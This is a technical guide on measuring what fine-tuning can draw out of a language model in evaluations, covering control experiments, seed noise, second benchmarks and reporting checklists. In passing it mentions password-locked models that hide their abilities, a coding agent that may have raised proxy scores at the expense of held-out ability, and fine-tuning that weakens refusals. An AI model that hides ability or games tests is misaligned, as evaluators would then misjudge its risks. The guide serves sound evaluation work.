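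Suppose the evaluator in the invented example trains a copy of the model with the questions hidden, and this copy gets 170 of the 500 test questions right. She can then compare the original model with the normally trained one, first on those 170 questions and then on the other 330.

| Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 170 that the copy got right | 50% | 90% |
| 330 that the copy got wrong | 38% | 46% |
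| All 500 | 42% | 61% |

The gain is 19 points overall but only 8 points on the 330 questions where the cues did not help the copy. The 8-point figure is a cautious estimate of the gain without cues, since some of those questions have options that point towards a wrong answer. If the gain were about 19 points in both groups, cues in the options would be an unlikely explanation for it.

She can also remove the options. Chandak and colleagues had models write free answers and used a second model to compare each answer with the correct one. On maths problems, the second model's judgements agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker, while multiple-choice scoring agreed poorly because it marked too many answers as correct. This method needs questions that make sense without their options, and a model fine-tuned to reply with a letter may need new demonstrations before it can write a full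 answer.

### Training on shuffled labels

Another control keeps the questions and options but shuffles the correct answers among the training examples. With four equally common letters, about 100 of the 400 answers will still be right by chance. The model can then learn the answer format and how common each letter is, but nothing about which answer belongs to which question.

Researchers often use this shuffled-label control with small classifiers. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of 13 language models to tell apart three kinds of evidence. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averaged 33%, which is chance, with shuffled ones. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) also found accuracy near one third when it shuffled the labels for three kinds of relation between concepts. In both cases, the high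 scores depended on the real labels and were unlikely to come from a fault in the program.

A language model fine-tuned on shuffled labels may still score above chance, because it could already answer some questions before training. If the model in the invented example scored 42% with a prompt, 46% after training on shuffled labels and 61% after training on real ones, 4 of the 19 points gained did not require correct answers. These points probably came from learning the answer format, but if one letter is more common than the others in the labels, the evaluator should check whether the model now overuses it. The 4 points may be an underestimate, since training on shuffled labels also teaches the model to give wrong answers.

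Training with uninformative labels can even help. In *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025), models fine-tuned with randomised labels did better on most new tasks than models with ordinary fine-tuning or none. This suggests that fine-tuning helps partly by giving the model practice with a type of task.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) trained models to rate text and replaced the explanations in the training data with random tokens. Most kinds of random text gave better results than no explanation, though real explanations did better still. Completely random dictionary words were the exception and sometimes made results slightly worse. A gain from adding explanations may therefore not come entirely from their content.

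Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether a model relies on real ability or on cues in the options, because neither helps it predict shuffled labels. For example, if long options are usually correct, a model can learn this from the real labels but not from the shuffled ones. The evaluator therefore still needs the hidden-question test.

Random errors are also a poor substitute for a weak demonstrator's mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared model-generated labels with correct labels that the researchers had randomly altered until both sets were equally accurate. The model-generated labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. A control with shuffled labels therefore tests something different from the poor-answer control described earlier, whose wrong answers came from a weak model and may have had useful patterns.

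### Scoring a second benchmark

The most direct way to test whether a model has learned an ability, and not just the quirks of one benchmark, is to score it on a second benchmark for the same ability, written by different people in a different format. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a partial version of this test in *PARETORSI-GYM*, a study of AI agents that fine-tune other models. Over five rounds, an agent searched a public library for training data, chose some, and trained a small open model with a LoRA adapter. After each round, the agent saw the model's answers and scores on proxy tests in maths, science, medicine, finance and code. For each subject, the researchers also kept a held-out test that the agents never saw.

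In one case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, and the model's held-out maths accuracy fell from 65.3% before training to 58.7% after the final round. The agent may have raised its proxy scores at the expense of real ability, but the evidence is weak. The final score is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the fall is only about twice its standard error. The fall to 61.0% in the round with the best average proxy score is smaller but more consistent across seeds.

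Wang and colleagues also do not report the proxy maths score for this case, so it may have fallen too. Their plot for another agent, OpenAI's Codex, on the same model shows proxy and held-out scores moving in the same direction. The agents were trying to improve five subjects at once, and Claude Code's held-out scores rose by 4.3 points in medicine and 6.9 in code in the round with the best proxy score.

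The researchers blame short training solutions for the losses in maths. In a run they examined on another model, Olmo-3-7B, Claude Code chose short solutions to fit more examples into its token budget, and maths accuracy fell by 20.1 points in the first round. In the second round, the agent retrained the original model on long reasoning with only a seventh as many examples, and accuracy rose above its starting level. In a separate comparison, a person chose the training data for Qwen3-4B-Base from what an agent had collected, and its score on held-out maths rose to 72.5%. Poor data therefore explains the loss better than fitting the proxy test does.

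Most of the held-out tests could not have detected that a model had learned the quirks of a benchmark, because their questions came from the same benchmark as the proxy questions. In maths, both sets came from MATH500, and science, medicine and finance each drew both sets from their own benchmark. In medicine, Claude Code raised Ministral-3-3B's held-out score from 23.7% to 38.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the model learning to end its answer with an option letter, which the original model often failed to do. They had told the agents that teaching a format would not help on the held-out tests, but here it did, because the held-out questions required the same format.

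Code was the only subject with a separate benchmark for final testing. The agents saw scores on MBPP+, a set of Python problems, and the researchers tested the final models on HumanEval+, a different set. In the run with Codex on Qwen3-4B-Base, scores stayed within 3 points of the original model's on MBPP+ and rose by as much as 11 points on HumanEval+, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

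The study also illustrates the winner's curse. In 43 of 45 combinations of agent, model and subject, some other round beat the round with the best proxy score on the held-out test, by 2.0 points on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to having to pick one model for all five subjects. But with 300 held-out questions, an accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, the best of five equally good rounds would beat the average by about 2.3 points by luck alone.

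An evaluator who adds a second benchmark should score the model on it before and after training. If her 19-point gain on the first benchmark comes with a 15-point gain on free-answer questions written by other people, the model has probably become better at using its knowledge of the subject. A 2-point gain would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned the first benchmark's cues, or it might know the answers but reply to the free-answer questions with a single letter. She can tell these apart by reading the wrong answers and by training another copy of the model on a few demonstrations in the second benchmark's format.

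## How much the score moves when only the random seed changes

A gain that shows up on two benchmarks may still come from one lucky training run. An evaluator who changes only the random seed can get a different score. In one recent study the difference was almost 8 points, more than the researchers got from any change to their training data or recipe.

### What the seed controls

The seed can affect a score in four ways.

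- Adapter initialisation: a LoRA adapter starts with random numbers in one of its two matrices. Full-weight training has no such step, because every weight starts at the value the developer released.
- Data order: the program shuffles the examples before each epoch. In the invented example, the seed decides which eight questions go into each of the 150 steps.
- Dropout: some recipes set a random share of the model's internal numbers to zero at each training step, which discourages memorising.
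- Sampled answers: at a temperature of zero, the model always writes its most probable next token. At higher temperatures the program draws the token by chance, so the same trained model can score differently each time.

Initialisation, data order and dropout change the trained model, while sampling changes only the test. Small differences early in training can grow, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

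The split into training, validation and test sets needs its own fixed seed. If the training seed also changes the split, each run is tested on different questions, and the evaluator can't tell whether a change in score came from the model or the test.

### Training noise and item noise

Suppose the evaluator runs one recipe k times and averages the scores on one test set. The variance of that average is

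σ²_train / k + σ²_items

Here σ_train is the standard deviation between runs, and σ_items is the standard error from having a limited number of questions. Extra runs shrink only the training term, because if the 500 questions happen to be easy, they are easy for every run.

With 500 questions and an accuracy near 60%, σ_items is 2.2 points. If σ_train is 4.4 points, the standard error is 4.9 points for a single run and 2.9 points for the average of five runs. Adding more runs cannot reduce it below 2.2 points. The table gives the standard error for three amounts of training noise.

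| Training noise (σ_train) | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 points | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 4.4 points | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

In the top row, extra runs help very little, and the evaluator would do better to write more questions. The values 2.0 and 0.7 come from the 15-seed adapter comparison, for LoRA before and after tuning the learning rate, so a good learning-rate sweep may save more runs than it uses.

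Training noise on a small test set is partly an effect of its size. Two runs with the same true accuracy will still get different questions right. If they disagree on 20% of the questions, those disagreements alone give a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs on 500 questions, and 3.2 points on the 100 validation questions. (The formula counts these disagreements in both terms, so it slightly overstates the error.)

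When two recipes are tested on the same questions, much of the item noise cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the training noise of both recipes remains. With one run each and a σ_train of 4.4, training noise alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

### Three runs of a Greek-language recipe

The 4.4 points come from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, who fine-tuned open models to write their reasoning in Greek. They did not test for dangerous abilities. After building and comparing several training sets, they checked how far a score moved when only the seed changed. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times on the same examples with a rank-32 adapter. The seed set the adapter's starting numbers and the data order. The model answered at a temperature of zero, so sampling did not affect the scores. They scored each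 run on 1,000 Greek questions in maths, common sense and logic.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores have a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos concluded that the differences they had been interpreting, all from single runs, were no larger than noise. They then calculated how many runs a proper comparison would need:

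n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of seeds per recipe, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting one that does. They would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

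The formula does not account for item noise, so eleven runs per arm would establish a difference only on these 1,000 questions. The difference might be smaller on a different 1,000.

### How far to trust the 4.4 points

Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 3 runs per arm at the lower end of that interval and about 406 at the upper end. An evaluator who uses this formula to plan runs needs to estimate the standard deviation from more than three runs.

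The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two scores near 76 and one near 69 look more like runs that occasionally fail. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three lands about 8 points low. One failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate between about 1% and 91%, so that estimate is no more reliable than the standard deviation.

Most of the drop came from the logic questions. If the overall score is a plain average of the three subjects, the average of maths and common sense was 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6 in the three runs, a much narrower spread. For each logic question, the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score is its average accuracy across these three classes. In one comparison between seeds, accuracy on true statements fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model answered "unknown", while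 accuracy on the other two classes stayed about the same. A 67-point fall in one of three classes, within one of three subjects, lowers the overall score by about 7.5 points, so one shift in how readily the model answers "unknown" could account for almost the entire seed effect.

The low run also left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers. When the line was missing, the scorer searched the rest of the text for an answer, so the model did not automatically lose the point, but it probably lost some points this way. An evaluator who sees one low run should check its format failures and subject scores before concluding that the recipe brings out less ability.

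Kirouane and Petrocheilos also compare their training noise with a sampling error of ±3.4 points and call the training noise roughly twice as large. The 7.7-point range across three runs is about twice 3.4, but a range isn't directly comparable to a sampling error. With 1,000 questions and 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points and the 95% interval is ±2.7, so ±3.4 is probably a 95% interval for an average of three unequal subjects. That would make the standard error 1.7 points, and the training standard deviation of 4.4 is about 2.5 times as large. If ±3.4 were a standard error, the ratio would be only 1.3. Training noise is larger on either reading, but this is uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of its standard deviation.

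Ranges are hard to compare when the number of runs differs, because the range tends to grow with more runs. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the average range is 7.4 points for three runs, 10.2 for five and 13.5 for ten.

One effect held up when Kirouane and Petrocheilos pooled their earlier runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that then had a second phase, which mixed in ordinary conversations, averaged 66.7. About 0.08% of random regroupings of the 15 runs would produce a gap that large. Pooling runs with slightly different recipes takes less compute than repeating each recipe 11 times, but the two groups also used different mixtures of training-set versions. When the researchers regrouped runs only within the same version, just 16 arrangements were possible, and the figure rose to 12.5%. Giving both groups the same versions from the start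 would avoid this problem.

### One recipe, 440 harmful requests

Seed noise matters just as much when the score measures what a model is willing to do. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions. They ran each combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. A further experiment, in which they trained the Llama model on its own answers, brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. The score is the share of requests the checkpoint fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

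Training on the two instruction sets raised that share substantially in all four combinations, so the main finding does not depend on the seed, but the size of the increase does. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on the Dolly instructions scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A developer with a limit of 0.78 could have approved or rejected the same recipe depending on the seed.

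That case seems to come from tests at a temperature of 0.7, so the 9-point gap includes random variation from sampling the answers. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, and five runs would then span at most 4.6 points on average. The observed gap is about twice that, which suggests that the trained models themselves differed. But it is the widest gap among many conditions, and the typical gap was smaller.

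Scoring one checkpoint several times separates the two sources without any further training. Fraser and colleagues did this five times for each base model and for one fine-tuned version at each epoch, and the scores generally spread more widely after fine-tuning. If the evaluator scores each of k runs m times, the variance of the average becomes

σ²_train / k + σ²_answers / (km) + σ²_items

where σ_answers is the standard deviation between repeated tests of one checkpoint. Testing the same checkpoint a hundred times would remove the answer noise and leave the training noise untouched.

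The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped heavily. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with only one trained model might have reached a different conclusion about the effect of temperature.

### Differences between tasks and data sizes

A spread measured on one task may not apply to another. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using seven training set sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples for each task. Accuracy rose with as few as 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved until the training set reached a certain size, and then it rose sharply. The tasks differed most at the small sizes, and scores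 tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

These are differences between tasks, so they do not measure seed variance, but they suggest where it might be large. Where the score rises sharply as training examples are added, 400 examples might be enough with one seed and too few with another. The seed should matter less on a task that levelled off at 50 examples. The invented example has 400 training questions, a size at which many tasks were still improving. The Greek study trained on about 59,000 examples, which is another reason not to apply its 4.4-point figure here.

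Je and Raffel also smoothed their curves. When a larger training set gave a lower score, they replaced that score with the best one from a smaller set. This was rarely necessary, and it suits their purpose, since a practitioner would keep the better model. But it is wrong for studying noise, because it makes lucky runs look like progress. If extra data made no difference and each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, a smoothed curve with seven sizes would still rise by 2.7 points on average. Their seven repeated measurements do not show how much fine-tuning scores vary either, because they repeated the method for predicting how much data a task needs, not the fine-tuning.

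### Failed runs in the time of BERT

Researchers knew that some random seeds produce bad runs well before today's chat models. People fine-tuned BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, for tasks such as classifying sentences. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the random seeds. On the small datasets, many runs diverged partway through training. The researchers varied the starting weights and the data order separately, and the two contributed about equally to the spread in scores. The best of the runs also scored well above previously published results for the same model.

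Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2021), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced the failed runs to gradients that shrank almost to nothing, so the model stopped learning. Other researchers had blamed small datasets, or the model forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. Training longer, with a low learning rate and a gradual warm-up, made failures much rarer. Runs that reached the same training loss still had noticeably different test scores.

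These failure rates are out of date. Fine-tuning BERT meant adding an output layer with random weights, while a LoRA adapter usually starts with no effect on the model. But the cause that Mosbach and colleagues found still gives an evaluator a reason to fix a recipe that often fails before running more seeds. An evaluator could use training loss to spot a run whose weights had stopped learning. The low-scoring run in the Greek study might have been harder to spot, since its reasoning was in Greek and about as long as that of the other two runs. Counting format failures on the validation set would probably have caught it.

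### Runs that are not independent

Changing the random seed can leave some sources of randomness fixed. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) report averages and standard deviations over three seeds for a model that answers questions about images. They disclose in an appendix that the seed did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs used the 665,000 training examples in the same order, so the spread reflects differences in starting weights and dropout but not in data order.

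Liu and Wu call their standard deviations a lower bound and expect the true ones to be modestly larger. They also argue that the values look typical for benchmarks of this kind, but this is weak evidence because a typical spread can still be too small. If data order mattered as much as the starting weights, as it did for BERT, the full standard deviation would be about 1.4 times the reported one. They would then need twice as many runs to detect the same difference, according to the seed-count formula. Their fix is one line of code that sets every random number generator just before training.

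Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in three stages to answer trivia questions and to judge whether it could answer them. Three runs of the final stage scored 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% on held-out questions, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. All three started from the same checkpoint, produced by a single run of the earlier stages, so the standard deviation leaves out any variation from those stages.

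That checkpoint had scored 69.9%. Three other runs of the earlier stages scored 66.5%, 67.0% and 66.5%, so the final-stage runs all began from the best of four starts. Fu and colleagues state that their final figures do not cover variation across the full pipeline. If the two sources of noise simply add, the standard deviation for the whole pipeline is

√(1.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.9 points

or nearly twice the figure for the final stage. The difference affects what the accuracy results can support. The final-stage runs averaged 68.0%, only 0.8 points above the original model's 67.2%, and a pipeline that began from one of the other three checkpoints might have shown no gain in accuracy at all.

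An evaluator who tests a developer's finished model has to start every run from that model, because it is what she is measuring. But if her own recipe produced the starting checkpoint, for instance by training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, she has to repeat both stages for each run. Likewise, five runs on one password-locked model test her recipe against only one lock, and another lock might be harder to remove.

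A researcher can check whether her runs share a data order by comparing their losses at the first training step. An ordinary LoRA adapter has no effect on the model at that point, so with the usual settings the loss depends only on which examples are in the first batch. If all her seeds give exactly the same first loss, the runs almost certainly share their data order. She can also compare the adapters' starting weights to see whether they differ between seeds.

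### The mean, the best run or every run

Researchers disagree about what to report from several runs. Some favor the mean because it estimates what the next person to use the recipe should expect, and it does not rise just because someone tried more seeds. But the mean can be far from every run's score. The three Greek runs average 73.8, and each scored more than 2 points above or below that, because two went well and one did not.

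Some people argue for reporting the best run, since a sensible user would throw away a failed run and train again. But the best score partly reflects luck with the test questions, so the model needs to be retested on new ones, and readers can learn little from the score unless they know how many runs there were. Publishing every score avoids both problems and lets readers calculate whatever they need. However, three or five scores show only roughly how scores are distributed, and a developer still needs a rule for deciding from them whether to release a model.

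When measuring the worst case, the number of runs matters more than their average score, because an attacker needs only one success. If a recipe succeeds with one seed in three, there is about a 30% chance that all three runs in a set of three will fail to show the ability. Bringing that chance below 5% takes eight runs.

A fair comparison of two models requires each model's mean score over the same number of runs and on the same test questions. With five runs per model and a σ_train of 4.4, training noise alone gives the difference between the means a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. The evaluator can use the same five data orders for both models. The order still changes from run to run, unlike the shared order in Liu and Wu's study, so the spread within each model still includes the effect of data order.

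An evaluator who takes the fixed-plan view reports the mean, with a standard error that includes both kinds of noise. Her plan also needs a rule for failed runs. Without one, she might discard a run like seed 43 as a failure when it lowers her preferred recipe's score, but keep it as ordinary noise when it lowers the other recipe's score.

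## What to report so that others can repeat the result

Other researchers can check a fine-tuned score in three ways, depending on what the evaluator publishes. If she publishes the model's answers, they can rescore them and catch errors in the scoring code. If she publishes the trained weights, they can test the same model on new questions. To find out whether the training recipe works, they have to train the model again from the start, so they need every setting she used.

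Retraining will rarely give exactly the same score. NAAIMES warns that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests into batches. The evaluator should therefore state how close a repeated score should be to the original. Suppose the evaluator and a colleague each average the scores from five runs on the same questions, and the standard deviation between runs is 2 points. The difference between their averages then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 2² / 5), or about 1.3 points. A gap of more than about 2.5 points would suggest that the colleague did something differently.

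### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were on | Applying the score to the released model when the evaluator trained an earlier one |
| Source of the data, and who or what wrote the answers | Blaming the model for weak demonstrations |
| Split rule and the size of each set | Expecting the same score on new passages after a random split |
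| Overlap audit, with its error rate | Taking "no overlap found" to rule out paraphrases |
| Template, system prompt, end token and which tokens count in the loss | Blaming the recipe when a rerun with a different prompt scores lower |
| Weights trained; for an adapter, its layers, r, α and multiplier | Treating an adapter's score as the limit for full-weight training |
| Optimiser, highest learning rate and schedule | Copying the learning rate into a set-up where it moves the weights much further |
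| Batch size, epochs and total steps | Assuming that three epochs on 40 examples is as much training as three on 400 |
| Every setting tried, with its validation score | Thinking that the first attempt worked |
| Selection rule | Reading the best of 12 test scores as a score on unseen questions |
| Seeds, what they changed, and the score of every run | Taking a lucky run for a typical one |
| Scoring code and the share of unreadable answers | Mistaking better formatting for more ability |
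| Controls, such as training on poor answers | Crediting the whole gain to the correct answers |
| Compute for the final run and for the whole search | Confusing a small search with a weak model |

If a report gives only a model's public name, readers can't tell which version the evaluator started from, because developers often test several versions before a release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention an OpenAI model whose version with safeguards did better on two such tests than the version without them. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing can also make it less capable.

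The learning-rate schedule matters because the highest rate describes only part of the run. In the invented example, a constant rate of 0.0002 over 150 steps adds up to 0.03. If the rate instead falls linearly from 0.0002 to zero, the total is about half that. Someone who tried to repeat this second run with a constant rate of 0.0002 would move the weights roughly twice as far in total.

A full list of attempts lets readers judge how hard the evaluator searched. Most papers in the LoRA survey described earlier reported a single untuned learning rate. The compute used for the whole search is roughly what an attacker would need to find the recipe, while the compute used for the final run is what he would need if someone gave it to him.

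### What existing guidance covers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its elicitation protocol in July 2025 as part of its *Science of Evaluations* series. AISI expects its researchers to set a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study, guard against leakage and deal with differences between the training and test data. It also expects them to share results in a consistent format, including experiments that failed to raise a score, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Outside readers need to know about the failed experiments too, because a low score is more convincing after twenty serious attempts to raise it than after two.

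AISI publishes its full checklist separately. Its summary gives no guidance on learning rates, epochs, adapters or training seeds.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should also record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code, and label each log as a debugging, development or final test run. Evaluators who fine-tune also have to record the training recipe.

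She also has to adapt the suggested data split, which is 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. The training and validation sets both have to come from the tuning items. With 1,000 questions, the final test would have 200 to 300, and a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 3 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items usually matters more.

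McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts. It has 28 reporting criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Developers earn half a point on the elicitation criterion if they describe any fine-tuning, and a full point if they also describe the dataset. McCaslin and colleagues cite the complaint that the phrase "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than a description of the data and methods. Other criteria cover the model version, the number of test items, the mean or maximum score, its uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other test conditions.

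The elicitation criterion requires a high degree of detail but does not list the learning rate, the epochs, the trained weights or the split. A strict grader might therefore expect them, but a developer could probably earn full marks without them.

The criterion on the number of runs also has a gap, because a developer can meet it without measuring seed variance. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, a "run" is one pass through the whole test, so training one model and testing it ten times would be enough.

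Their sample figures illustrate why a reader needs to know what an interval includes. An invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The spread between runs would by itself give

1.96 × 8.2 / √10 ≈ 5.1 points either way

which is almost the whole interval. It therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. The best of the ten runs scored 68.8%, while chance alone would put the best of ten at about 60%. According to the sample text, that run used a slightly different prompt, so it would be clearer to report it as a separate condition.

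*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. Its requirements for data and code are stricter than STREAM's. Researchers should provide a permanent link to the dataset, the exact version of the code, the hardware and software they used, and a script that reproduces every result. They should also explain how they split the data, tuned the settings and chose the final model. Another item covers duplicates and related samples, such as several scans from one patient, which cause the same problem as four questions on one passage.

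Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons for requiring papers to share their code and data. One researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and failed with 93 of them. In another study, researchers had promised to share data on request for 1,792 biomedical papers, but did not provide it for 93% of them. Even with the code, the data and the authors' help, two journal editors could reproduce only 7 of 12 papers after 13 months of work. Checklists may encourage sharing. At one large conference, the proportion of submitted papers that included code and data rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% a year later, after the organisers introduced a checklist.

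REFORMS covers machine learning in general, so it has no items on chat templates, adapters or test questions that appeared in a model's pretraining data. Its item on tuning covers details of the process but does not explicitly require a score for every setting. Kapoor and colleagues regard large pretrained models as a grey area and leave authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful for such models. An evaluator who followed both STREAM and REFORMS would cover most of the table above but would still have to add the chat template, the adapter settings and the fine-tuning controls.

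### What developers disclose

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, also called model reports. McCaslin and colleagues argue that these often omit basic details of method, and that some developers change a published test without clearly explaining how. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports with STREAM. All three date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so we can't tell from the comparison whether developers have since changed their practice, or which training details system cards from the second half of 2026 give for fine-tuned tests. According to the same paper, several developers share many details privately with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, so people outside the company may have information that the public document omits.

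A reader of a current system card can first check who or what wrote the demonstrations, how many recipes the developer tried, and how many times it trained the final one. Greenblatt and colleagues could question Anthropic's test of Claude 3 only because they knew that an earlier Claude had written the training answers. If a card mentions fine-tuning without any of these details, the reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a poor recipe.

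### When the data or the model must stay private

An evaluator can't always publish everything. Training examples about dangerous pathogens could help an attacker directly, and a complete recipe would save him the work of searching for one. Several partial remedies let her support her result without releasing the dangerous parts.

A researcher can publish a hash of each private file before the test. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, so a reviewer who later receives the files can confirm that she hasn't altered them. The hash doesn't show that the examples were good or that they didn't overlap with the test. She should hash whole files, because if she hashed each multiple-choice answer separately, anyone could recover the answers by hashing A, B, C and D and comparing. She also has to disclose every plan she hashed, because otherwise she could register ten and reveal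 only the one that worked.

Another option is to run the same recipe on a harmless task in the same format, such as ordinary biology exam questions, and publish all of it. Outsiders who get the same score confirm that the code and settings work as described, but they don't confirm the score on the hazardous task. The best settings may differ between the two tasks. In the password-lock study, the learning rate for multiple-choice questions was ten times lower than for the other tasks. The harmless version should therefore include the whole search for settings as well as the final run.

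Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic dataset when the real data must stay private, as researchers did in a study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm. This suits patient records, because synthetic records can preserve the statistical patterns without describing real people. Hazardous questions are harder to replace this way, because realistic substitutes may also be hazardous.

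McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a national AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the model report. The statement is more useful if the reviewer explains what the review involved. Reading a summary can reveal an obvious flaw and inspecting the files can reveal leakage, but only retraining the model with new seeds tests whether the result can be repeated.

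If only the developer holds a model's weights, outsiders can't retrain it unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and the service may hide the optimiser or the adapter's rank. Kapoor and colleagues add that proprietary models can change without adequate notice. The evaluator should record the date and the model's identifier, mark any hidden setting "not disclosed", and save the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before fine-tuning it. If the model's score on those questions before fine-tuning later changes by more than chance would explain, the model or the service has probably changed, and a failure to repeat the result is weak evidence against the original training recipe.

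### A report to copy

NAAIMES recommends approving the plan, and even a draft of the report, before testing starts. Before she sees a test score, the evaluator can fill in every line below except the results. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about new passages from the same source |
| Model | Model X, 8 billion weights, public release of 2 March, usual safeguards on; hash of weights attached |
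| Data | 1,000 questions on 250 passages; two subject experts wrote the questions and answers |
| Split | By passage: 100 for training, 25 for validation, 125 for testing (400, 100 and 500 questions) |
| Overlap audit | No shared 13-word sequences; the check found 50 of 50 planted copies and 10 of 50 planted paraphrases |
| Format | Developer's chat template, no system prompt, reasoning off; loss on the answer letter and end token only |
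| Planned recipe | LoRA on all attention and MLP layers, r = 16, α = 16, multiplier 1; Adam; batches of 8; 3 epochs (150 steps) |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.0002 over 10 steps, then falls in a straight line to zero |
| Adapter search, validation scores | Rates 0.00002, 0.00006, 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.002: 45%, 54%, 61%, 60%, 38%. At 0.0002, 1.5 epochs: 56%; 6 epochs: 60% |
| Full-weight search, validation scores | Rates 0.000006, 0.00002, 0.00006: 57%, 64%, 49% |
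| Selection rule | Planned recipe: best adapter setting on validation. Best run: highest validation score of all 15 trained models, excluding controls |
| Seeds 1 to 5 | Change the adapter's starting weights and data order. Validation: 59%, 57%, 62%, 60%, 63%. Test: 58%, 60%, 61%, 62%, 64% |
| Scoring | Exact letter, one attempt, temperature zero; code version attached. Unreadable answers: 25% before training, 1% after |
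| Prompted score | 42%, or 46% with lenient scoring; best of three prompts on validation |
| **Planned estimate** | **61%, the average of five runs; 95% interval 55% to 67%** |
| **Best run found** | **63%, full-weight training, one run; one-sided 95% upper limit 67.5%** |
| Controls | Trained on poor answers: 50%. Trained with the question hidden: 34%; on the 330 questions this copy missed, the normal gain was 8 points |
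| Compute | 17 training runs, 31 hours of graphics-processor time; 0.5 hours for one planned run and 8 for the best run |
| Changes to the plan | None; hashes of the plan and split published before the first test score |
| Limits | Cues in the answer options may explain much of the gain. A longer search might find a better run |

The interval for the planned estimate includes noise from both the questions and the seeds. The 500 questions contribute a standard error of 2.8 points, as worked out earlier for a group split, and the spread between seeds contributes 1.0. Together they give 2.9 points. The upper limit for the best run includes only the noise from the questions, because it describes one trained model that someone could save and use.

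The full-weight run is listed as the "best run found" because it had a higher validation score than the adapter trained with seed 5. The adapter scored 64% on the test, one point more than the full-weight run.
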